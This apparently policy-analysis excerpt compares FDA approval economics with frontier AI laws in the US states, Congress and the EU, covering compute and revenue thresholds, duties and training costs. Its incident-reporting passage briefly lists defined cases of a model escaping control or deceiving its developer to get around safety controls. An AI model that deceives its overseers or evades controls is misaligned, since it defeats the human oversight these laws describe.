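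Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, and that they fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines. Pioneers seem to have to work out what evidence the FDA wants, and followers can then use the answer without repeating that work. Drug trials follow a fairly standard sequence whatever the disease, which may be why being first isn't the same disadvantage for drugs.

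Small firms are less likely to be pioneers. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Stern considers this consistent with delay costing such firms more, but it could also reflect a lack of research money, which a guideline would not fix.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen use Stern's result to argue that uncertainty does more harm than the rules themselves. The result supports this view better than any evidence from GDPR does, because a guideline can reduce uncertainty without relaxing the legal standard. But it doesn't show that uncertainty matters more than the cost of the trials, which a pioneer must also pay.

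### What happens when the licence gets lighter

The FDA sometimes moves an entire type of device to lighter regulation without changing the rules for similar types. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used these moves to measure how licensing affects market entry.

Class III devices carry the most risk and generally need full approval with clinical evidence. Makers of most Class II devices need only show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and makers of most Class I devices just register their facilities. In a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies that Rogers cites, the average FDA-related cost was $75 million for full approval and $24 million for the equivalence route. Moving a device from Class III to Class II could therefore save a startup about $50 million.

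Rogers studied 12 such moves the FDA made on its own initiative. Compared with similar device types, patents and device submissions rose by between 140% and 337%, depending on the measure and the comparison group. The entry of companies that had never submitted a device before rose by 600% from a low base, from one newcomer per device type every ten years to about seven. The least experienced quarter of firms increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced quarter by about 50%.

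Established companies entered too, and the number moving into a newly reclassified device type rose fivefold. Discussing an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler reported in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* that newcomers supplied only about 30% of the additional devices. The costly licence had kept out startups, but it had also protected companies already selling a device from other large companies.

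To check whether newcomers were incumbents under another name, Rogers examined 20 new makers of spinal implants, a category that the FDA moved in 2008, and found only one subsidiary. The median founding year was 2011, and larger companies bought only two of the 20 over the next 13 years.

The move from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on entry. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. The estimated drop in the price of outpatient procedures using these devices was 32% when a language model matched the devices to procedures, and about 14% when professional coders did. No comparable price drop followed the moves from Class III to Class II.

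The safety results are less certain. After devices moved to Class I, hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61% to 71%. Rogers argues that lightly regulated firms have more to fear from lawsuits because they can no longer defend themselves by showing that they satisfied the FDA. The gains came mainly from larger firms, which have assets to lose. A small firm can avoid paying a large award by going bankrupt, so lighter licensing in this case favoured startups partly by leaving them with less of the risk. After moves to Class II, where the defence remained, Rogers found no consistent change in safety, though the preferred estimate suggested more hospitalisations.

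Fiedler pointed out that the FDA's injury database began collecting reports from hospitals, distributors and manufacturers in different years during the 1990s, around the time of many of the moves to Class I, so an apparent change in safety could partly reflect a change in reporting. In a later version, Rogers added checks, including measuring serious events as a share of all reports and as a rate per procedure, and reached similar conclusions.

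Fiedler's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the FDA chose devices it considered safe enough for lighter rules, and these differ greatly from the devices that stayed in Class III. The entry results show that approval costs can hold back small firms even in an established market, but not what would happen if the FDA stopped reviewing the riskiest new products.

### Small firms now originate most new drugs

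Small companies invent most new medicines, despite the expense of approval and the advantage it gives experienced firms. According to IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S* (2025), small companies originated 65% of the new drugs launched worldwide between 2020 and 2024, or 58% excluding those launched only in China. Their share was 43.5% in 2005–2009.

IQVIA Institute counts companies with less than $200 million in yearly research spending and less than $500 million in revenue, judged by their size when they filed the first patent or began the first trial. Many of these firms are much larger than a team of seven. But other counts point the same way:

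- For first-in-class drugs, which work in a way that no earlier drug did, *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022* credits small and medium-sized firms with 62% of those approved in 2019–2022, up from 49% in 2011–2014.
- Biotech companies originated 138 of the 237 drugs that received priority review between 1998 and 2016, says Cambridge Judge Business School, while spending less than half as much as the pharmaceutical industry.
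- In an incomplete count for 2025, DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation* (2025) gives small and mid-sized companies 19 of 28 approvals. That figure covers everyone outside the 20 largest companies, and records who won the approval, not who invented the drug.

Firm size and venture backing are different measures, and the figures for venture backing are older. LifeSciVC's *Exploring Company Contributions To The Origination Of New Medicines* (2016) found that companies that had at some point raised venture capital helped originate 54% of the new drugs approved in the previous five years. For companies with venture backing in the past 15 years, the figure was 29%. Regeneron and Vertex, which went public in the early 1990s, are among the companies counted only in the first figure.

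None of this refutes Thomas. In *Economics of the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Danzon (2006) accepts that the 1962 rules favoured large firms, and attributes the later change to the biotechnology revolution, which moved discovery towards small companies. Rogers's results for devices suggest that there might be even more startups if approval were cheaper. But startups have flourished under strict licensing for decades, so anyone making the simple version of the entrenchment claim needs to explain how they manage it.

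### How a startup gets a drug through

A biotech startup rarely needs the whole cost of approval up front, because trials come in stages and each result changes what the drug is worth. Suppose an approved drug would be worth $1 billion. Phase I costs $10 million and succeeds half the time, Phase II costs $40 million and succeeds 30% of the time, and Phase III costs $200 million and succeeds 60% of the time. A drug that has passed Phase II is worth $400 million on average, which is 60% of $1 billion less the $200 million still to pay. A drug that has only passed Phase I is worth $80 million, which is 30% of $400 million less $40 million. So the startup needs $10 million to start, rather than the $250 million for all three phases, and has an even chance of then owning a drug worth $80 million. If Phase I succeeds, it can sell the company, license the drug, or raise money for the next stage.

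The startup still bears some of the later costs. If the FDA asked for a larger Phase III trial that cost another $50 million, the drug would be worth $65 million after Phase I instead of $80 million. The buyer would pay for the trial but offer less for the drug.

Patents make such a sale possible because a startup can show a buyer its molecule and trial results without leaving the buyer free to copy the molecule. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and trials and review use up much of that time. American law can restore up to five years for a drug, but European device makers get no such compensation. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 model in which three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%.

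The licence also protects an approved startup from copies, because their makers need approval too. *Peltzman Revisited* found that more generic manufacturers entered and prices fell after the FDA's 2017 reforms made generics easier to approve. It also estimated that easier copying discourages innovation, but that consumers gained overall.

Fee waivers give small firms limited help. A company with fewer than 500 employees can usually avoid the application fee on its first drug, which saves it more than $4 million. That helps a firm with no sales, but the saving is less than 2% of the trial costs in the example above, and it comes after the company has already paid them.

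Orphan-drug rules offer broader benefits, mainly for drugs that treat diseases with fewer than 200,000 patients in the United States. The developer gets a tax credit for a quarter of its trial costs, usually an exemption from the application fee, and seven years in which the FDA won't approve the same drug from a competitor for that disease. Trials for rare diseases also tend to be smaller because there are few patients to enrol. Half of the novel drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases.

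Large companies also use these rules. They hold 56% of the FDA's orphan approvals, while relatively small companies hold 30%, according to *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*. Some of the large companies' drugs will have come from startups. The tax credit also helps profitable companies more, because a startup with no taxable profit has to wait to use it.

### Who ends up selling the drug

Small companies sell far fewer drugs than they invent. They filed the FDA application for 126 (46%) of the 273 new drugs launched in the United States between 2020 and 2024, according to the IQVIA Institute. Many other drugs they invented had passed to a larger company before the application was filed.

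More drugs change hands after launch. Over the past decade, 176 small companies first launched 197 new drugs in the United States, 40% of all new drugs launched there. By the time of the count, 69 of the companies (about 39%) had kept their drug and were still operating, larger companies had bought 58, and 21 had licensed the drug out. The acquisitions were worth more than $171 billion, including $39 billion that AstraZeneca paid for Alexion. If the drugs were spread evenly among the small companies, only about one in six of the decade's new drugs is still with the small company that launched it.

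A founder who sells a startup for a billion dollars does well, and the prospect of such a sale helps attract venture capital. But large companies end up with much of the market, partly because of licensing and partly because a company also needs factories, a sales force and contracts with insurers. The arrangement also leaves startups dependent on a few sources of money. A startup that can't go public has less bargaining power with a buyer, and in 2025 biotech companies raised only $3 billion by going public, the least in ten years according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding dropped 20% in 2025*.

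Drug approval therefore seems compatible with plenty of entry by startups and with lasting positions for large sellers.

### What carries over to AI models

Familiarity with the applicant would probably matter to an AI regulator much as it did to the FDA. Officials would soon know a lab that submitted several models a year better than they knew a newcomer. Stern's results suggest that published test standards would help, particularly the first developer to submit a new kind of system.

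The biotech route to market applies less well to AI. A patent on a molecule gives a startup something definite to sell before the drug is approved. AI developers mostly protect their models by keeping the weights and training methods secret, and competitors often reach similar performance within months by other means. An AI startup that had to look for a buyer before it could launch would often have less to offer.

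AI companies also have much less time to profit from a product. A wait of 7.2 months uses up about a fifth of a pioneering device's exclusive period, but it would use up 60% of the commercial life of a model that is obsolete after a year. Proposals to block or delay AI models could therefore hurt developers even if the delays were far shorter than a drug trial. On the other hand, developers can run many tests on a model in days or weeks, because they don't have to follow patients for years. A delay that applied only to the most advanced models would also give companies that are behind time to catch up. Drug regulation doesn't help followers in this way, since a follower with a new molecule has to run its own trials.

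Approval for a drug covers one product and the uses the company has tested. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, so the cost of one approval could be spread over far more revenue. But a drug's molecule doesn't change after approval, while developers update their models many times a year. If every update needed a new licence, the cost would recur, and companies with a permanent approvals department would cope best. If only new models above a high training-compute threshold needed a licence, a typical startup would never have to apply. The FDA has no equivalent exemption for small companies, which still have to run trials even when it waives their fee.

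## Whom the frontier AI laws cover and what they require

Under every frontier AI law in force or pending, a developer can release a new model without official approval, provided that it publishes certain documents by the day of release and reports serious incidents afterwards. How much it must publish depends on the training compute it has used and, under the American laws, on the developer's size. California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly identical laws, and a similar bill is pending in Congress. The European Union regulates the same models, and many smaller ones, under its AI Act of 2024.

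| Law | Status in December 2026 | Thresholds | Duties in the lower tier | Added duties above it | Maximum fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 10^26 operations; large developers also have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Short transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Safety framework; risk summaries; anonymous channel for staff | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
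| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Short transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Safety framework; risk summaries; ownership statement; share of the state's costs | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Short transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; whistleblower protection | As in New York, plus an anonymous channel; framework and yearly outside audit from 2028 | Same as New York |
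| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Pending in the House; a sponsor is rewriting it | 10^26 operations; large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Transparency report with risk assessments; incident reports | Large: framework, registration, yearly audit. Very large: continuing outside assessment | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaching an emergency order |
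| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Upper tier presumed above 10^25 operations; no size test | Technical documentation; copyright policy; summary of training data | Model testing; risk mitigation; incident reports; cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws apply only to foundation models, which developers train on broad data for a wide range of tasks. They do not cover specialised models, however much computing power developers used to train them.

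### A startup's first frontier model

A startup with investors' money but no revenue could train a general-purpose model with 9 × 10^25 operations without having any obligations under the American laws. If its next model needs 2 × 10^26 operations, the startup becomes a frontier developer when training begins, because the California definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces include anyone who has begun training and intends to use that much computing power. The startup would then be in the lower tier before it has a product to sell.

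A lower-tier developer's main duty is to publish a short transparency report by the day it releases a model. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists seven items for the report: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. California and Illinois require the same seven. Developers usually publish a model card describing each new model anyway, and a single card with these items meets the requirement in all three states. Lower-tier developers don't have to publish an assessment of the model's dangers, but they must not make misleading statements about them.

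The startup must also report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, but all three require a warning to the relevant authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The laws narrowly define four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm. They are death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving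 its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

California and Illinois prohibit all frontier developers, regardless of revenue, from punishing staff responsible for addressing these risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

California, New York and Illinois attach their main fines only to large frontier developers. California's penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets this limit. New York's clause is similar, as is the one in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, cited here in a version from before final passage. A startup that skipped a required transparency report would be breaking the law, but the attorney general couldn't fine it under these clauses.

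### What changes at $500 million in revenue

If the startup's 2028 revenue is $510 million, it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, because the state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year.

The company must now write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it controls internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three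 months.

The states require a company to describe its approach in a framework and then follow it, but they don't set a level of safety that the framework has to reach. A company can face a fine for breaking its own framework. A new entrant can therefore write a plan that fits its size, but every company also has a reason to promise little.

New York and Illinois also bar a large frontier developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement that names its main owners. Both states charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering the law, but neither law specifies what the shares are proportional to. If a state divides the cost equally, a company that has just passed $500 million will pay as much as the largest.

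Only Illinois requires outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) reports that a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act and examines its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted report. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

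California took a different approach to auditing on September 9, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate the auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors who check compliance with state AI law must register from 2029, and some can also seek a government credential. The laws don't require developers to buy an audit, although having one may reduce a developer's legal liability. On September 18 Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raised the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies and of a government-verified "kill switch", so California's requirements may grow.

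Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* notes that the three states' laws share a template that has in effect become a national standard, though they differ on audits, whistleblowers and the agencies in charge. They are therefore only partly the patchwork that critics of state AI laws often describe. Most of the differences affect large frontier developers. Companies in the lower tier mainly face different reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections.

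### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. Its coverage also begins at 10^26 operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the bill would require more of the smallest companies it covers than the state laws do. Their transparency reports would have to include the model's capabilities and risk assessments as well as its intended uses and restrictions. The maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules would be $1 million per violation per day, and the summary doesn't limit it to large developers.

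The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier has no size test, so a company with no revenue enters it by starting a big enough training run. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill focused only on a handful of companies and not on startups. His description fits the upper tiers but not the lowest.

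The second tier covers frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending. The bill counts affiliates and uses a 36-month period, so the spending threshold averages about $333 million a year. These companies would have to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and pay for a yearly independent audit. They would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally.

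The third tier covers companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. These companies would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. This federal verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risk, whereas the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has done what that state's act requires. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and if it found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce.

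The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power comes closest to licensing, and it would apply to frontier developers in every tier. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. A startup with one model has more to lose from a 90-day suspension than a company with ten. But the order requires a finding about that model, whereas a licensing system makes every applicant wait.

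The bill remains far from becoming law. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan instead released an outline of a rewritten version on November 19.

The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, a clause aimed at the three state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the rewrite would let more protective state laws stand, and that Trahan had not released its full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report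 that the rewrite would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Neither account mentions a change to the thresholds.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first. But Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, so Trahan's version is the better guide to future legislation. Under a federal minimum, developers would have to obey the federal rule and any stricter state rule, which would probably be hardest for the companies with the smallest legal departments.

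### The EU's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, and neither depends on the developer's revenue. The lower tier covers far more companies than the American laws do. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models are in the upper tier.

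The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous despite the computing power used. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold if it considers them equally risky.

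The first model from the startup with no revenue, at 9 × 10^25 operations, fell below every American threshold, but offering it in Europe would subject the company to the full set of duties. The act tells regulators to allow smaller companies simpler ways of complying, and it requires fines to be proportionate. These provisions protect the startup less than an exemption would, because it still has to comply and can't be sure in advance how much work will satisfy the Commission.

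The duties began on August 2, 2025, for new models, while developers of models already on the market have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Under the timetable in the 2024 act, the Commission could enforce these rules from August 2, 2026.

### How startups' objections shaped the thresholds

The American thresholds grew out of SB 1047, a failed bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, include a way to shut it down, and assess its risks before release, subject to outside auditing. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

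SB 1047's final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The developer would calculate the cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training. The bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. Wiener cited these dollar thresholds as proof that the bill would not harm startups.

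Many startups disagreed. More than a hundred signed a letter against the bill organised by Y Combinator, and Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against it. Most of the signatories had no prospect of spending $100 million on a training run, but they objected to effects that an exemption would not prevent. Many built products on models that larger companies released for free, and they feared that liability for misuse and the shutdown requirement would make those companies stop releasing them. Counting the companies above a threshold leaves out this kind of indirect burden.

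Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. In his veto message, however, Newsom argued that thresholds focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. By that reasoning, a threshold that exempted every startup would have made the problem worse.

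Wiener's next bill, SB 53, replaced most of SB 1047's safety requirements with publication requirements. As of early July 2025, it had only the 10^26 compute threshold. That month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), proposed adding a $100 million revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Amendments in September raised the test to $500 million. The committee's second analysis listed this change among the concessions to opponents, along with dropping the outside audits planned for 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

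The higher revenue threshold did not help every small company. Under the July amendments, all the duties fell on "large developers", so a company with less than $100 million in revenue would apparently have had no duties. The final law subjects such a company to the short-report, incident-reporting and whistleblower duties. Companies with revenues between $100 million and $500 million benefited most clearly, because they moved from the full set of duties to the light one.

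The version of New York's RAISE Act that became law in December 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level. Levi and colleagues' comparison of the states, written after the amendment, still lists a $100 million computing-cost test and a threshold of 100 casualties for New York, but the amended text contains neither.

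Illinois copied the California figures. A Utah bill, HB 286, also used them, but it died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026 used the same test, setting the upper tier at $500 million in revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, expected that tier to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced seven weeks later relied mainly on spending instead.

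Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would set a computing threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in the state laws, but would exempt any company with neither $500 million in AI revenue nor $1 billion in AI research spending.

### What each test measures and misses

Developers can plan training compute in advance, so they usually know before a run whether the law will apply. At full speed, a run on 10,000 of the chips in a16z's example would pass the EU threshold in about three days and the American one in 29. Real runs take longer because chips never work at full speed throughout.

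Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one that was above it two years ago. The American definitions count compute used for the original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. They don't count the compute a finished model uses to answer a question, although letting a model reason for longer can make it considerably more capable. Training compute also doesn't show whether a company can afford a compliance department.

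SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have kept hobbyists and small companies outside the law as chips improved. If the price of computing halves, a developer can perform twice as many operations before passing the threshold. But the test counted only the market price of the computing for a single model, not salaries, data or failed experiments.

Revenue is much easier to check, and it measures ability to pay. The state laws count all revenue, whether or not it comes from AI, and include that of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A large company therefore can't escape the upper tier by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. A startup that a large company has bought is also in the upper tier. A startup in which a large company holds only a small minority stake normally isn't, because minority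 investors rarely have control. For the same reason, the revenue of investors' other companies normally doesn't count toward the total for most venture-backed startups, although the laws don't define "control".

The FRONTIER Act's spending test is meant to cover laboratories that raise billions before they sell anything, which a revenue test would miss. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, defines the relevant spending as money for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, however the company accounts for it. This partly answers a16z's question about whose costs to include, since a company that refines another developer's model would count only its own spending. Companies will still have to decide how much of an engineer's salary belongs to development and how much to serving customers. Because security and evaluation count, spending more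 on safety moves a company closer to the threshold.

Three invented companies, each with a model above 10^26 operations, show how much the choice of test matters:

- A laboratory has spent $3 billion of investors' money and has no sales. It stays in the lower tier under the state laws and under the FRONTIER Act, which requires $50 million in revenue as well as the spending. Anthropic's proposal would cover it, because either test is enough.
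- A retailer with $20 billion in sales has spent $150 million on AI. The states treat it as a large frontier developer, but the FRONTIER Act does not, and Anthropic's proposal would leave it out unless it earned over $500 million from AI.
- A young company has $60 million in revenue and has spent $1.2 billion in three years. It is large under the FRONTIER Act but in the lower tier in all three states.

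The third company is the kind of challenger that a16z wants to protect, and the state laws protect it better. But they also let a company capable of building a dangerous model operate without publishing a plan for handling the danger. The spending test puts more of a burden on well-funded newcomers but closes part of that gap. Under either approach, the companies affected have at least enough money to train a frontier model.

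The thresholds will also need revision, as a16z's "time bomb" objection implies. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them, because the September amendments removed the attorney general's power to do so by regulation. In New York and Illinois, too, officials recommend changes and legislators must enact them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, and the European Commission can amend its computing threshold without new legislation. If the states don't update their thresholds, cheaper computing will bring more small companies into the lower tier each year, but those companies will not enter the upper tier until their revenue passes $500 million.

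## Which companies cross the thresholds

A single training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American frontier laws, costs roughly $140 million to $270 million in computing. Most startups never raise that much. A few have raised many times more, and the dispute over whether the laws apply to startups is mostly about them.

### What 10^26 operations cost

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with this formula:

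cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in real training, where it spends much of its time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Meta achieved 41% of that when it trained Llama 3 405B, according to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025). At that utilisation, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations take 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million at $2 an hour.

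a16z quotes four quadrillion operations a second for an H100, which is ten times its actual speed because the figure is a theoretical peak at lower precision. At the actual speed, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to pass the American threshold, rather than 29.

Two dollars was a fair price for a long rental in 2025, but chips have become more expensive since. The table uses November 2026 rental prices from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). For what a chip costs a large cloud company that owns it, the table uses a July 2026 estimate from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*. It assumes 40% utilisation throughout. For Nvidia's newer B200 and GB200 chips, it uses the GB200's peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15, which slightly overstates the B200's speed.

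| Chip and price per hour | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Cost of 10^26 (American threshold) | Cost of 10^25 (EU upper tier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 | 69 million | $139 million | $14 million |
| H100, reserved, $3.26 | 69 million | $226 million | $23 million |
| H100, on demand, $3.92 | 69 million | $272 million | $27 million |
| B200, on demand, $7.99 | 28 million | $222 million | $22 million |
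| GB200, owned, $1.86 | 28 million | $52 million | $5 million |

A company that owns its chips pays less than a quarter of the on-demand rental price. The gap would be smaller in practice because a startup would negotiate a better rate for a training run this large. Owners have this advantage over renters with or without regulation.

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a slightly weaker version of the H100, which puts the cost between $120 million and $560 million. Training at 8-bit precision also roughly halves the cost of reaching the threshold, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second at that precision and California's definition counts every operation equally.

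The final run is also only a small part of what a model costs to develop. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. At those ratios, a company that spends $139 million on final runs spends between $600 million and $1.4 billion on research computing. A company that copies proven methods might spend less, though three companies are too few to show how much. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research computing in a year, about the price of one run at the American threshold.

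### Which developers are above 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly disclosed models through mid-2025 that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. Six of their twelve developers were young AI companies funded largely by investors: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, France's Mistral, Inflection, and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). These six made 21 of the 33 models, so the EU's upper tier included venture-backed companies from the start.

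Most of the estimates are rough, though Inflection reported its own figure of exactly 10^25. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from a model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it thinks fell below 10^25 but can't rule out. Developers know their own totals, so this uncertainty is a problem for outsiders checking who should comply rather than for the companies.

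Far fewer models are known to have passed 10^26. The first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its estimated total is 4.6 × 10^26, which Epoch AI considers fairly precise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 may have been next, at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI calls that number speculative and gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

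For the other leading labs, the best evidence is how many chips they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide but hardly matter here, because OpenAI could pass the 10^26 threshold in about 33 days by giving one twentieth of its chips to a single training run. It would be surprising if any of the five had stayed below the threshold through 2026.

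### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic easily qualify as large frontier developers under the state laws. Their status in 2026 depends on their 2025 revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion that year, and that OpenAI's reached $13 billion by August. By August 2026, Anthropic's was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was over $40 billion. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated by comparison because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share.

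OpenAI and Anthropic would probably also be in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, which begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. It spent around $17 billion on computing in 2025, about half of it for research, so it passed $10 billion in those two years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. With spending growing fourfold a year, that implies about $34 billion over three years. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this went to development rather than serving customers, but 30% would be enough to pass $10 billion.

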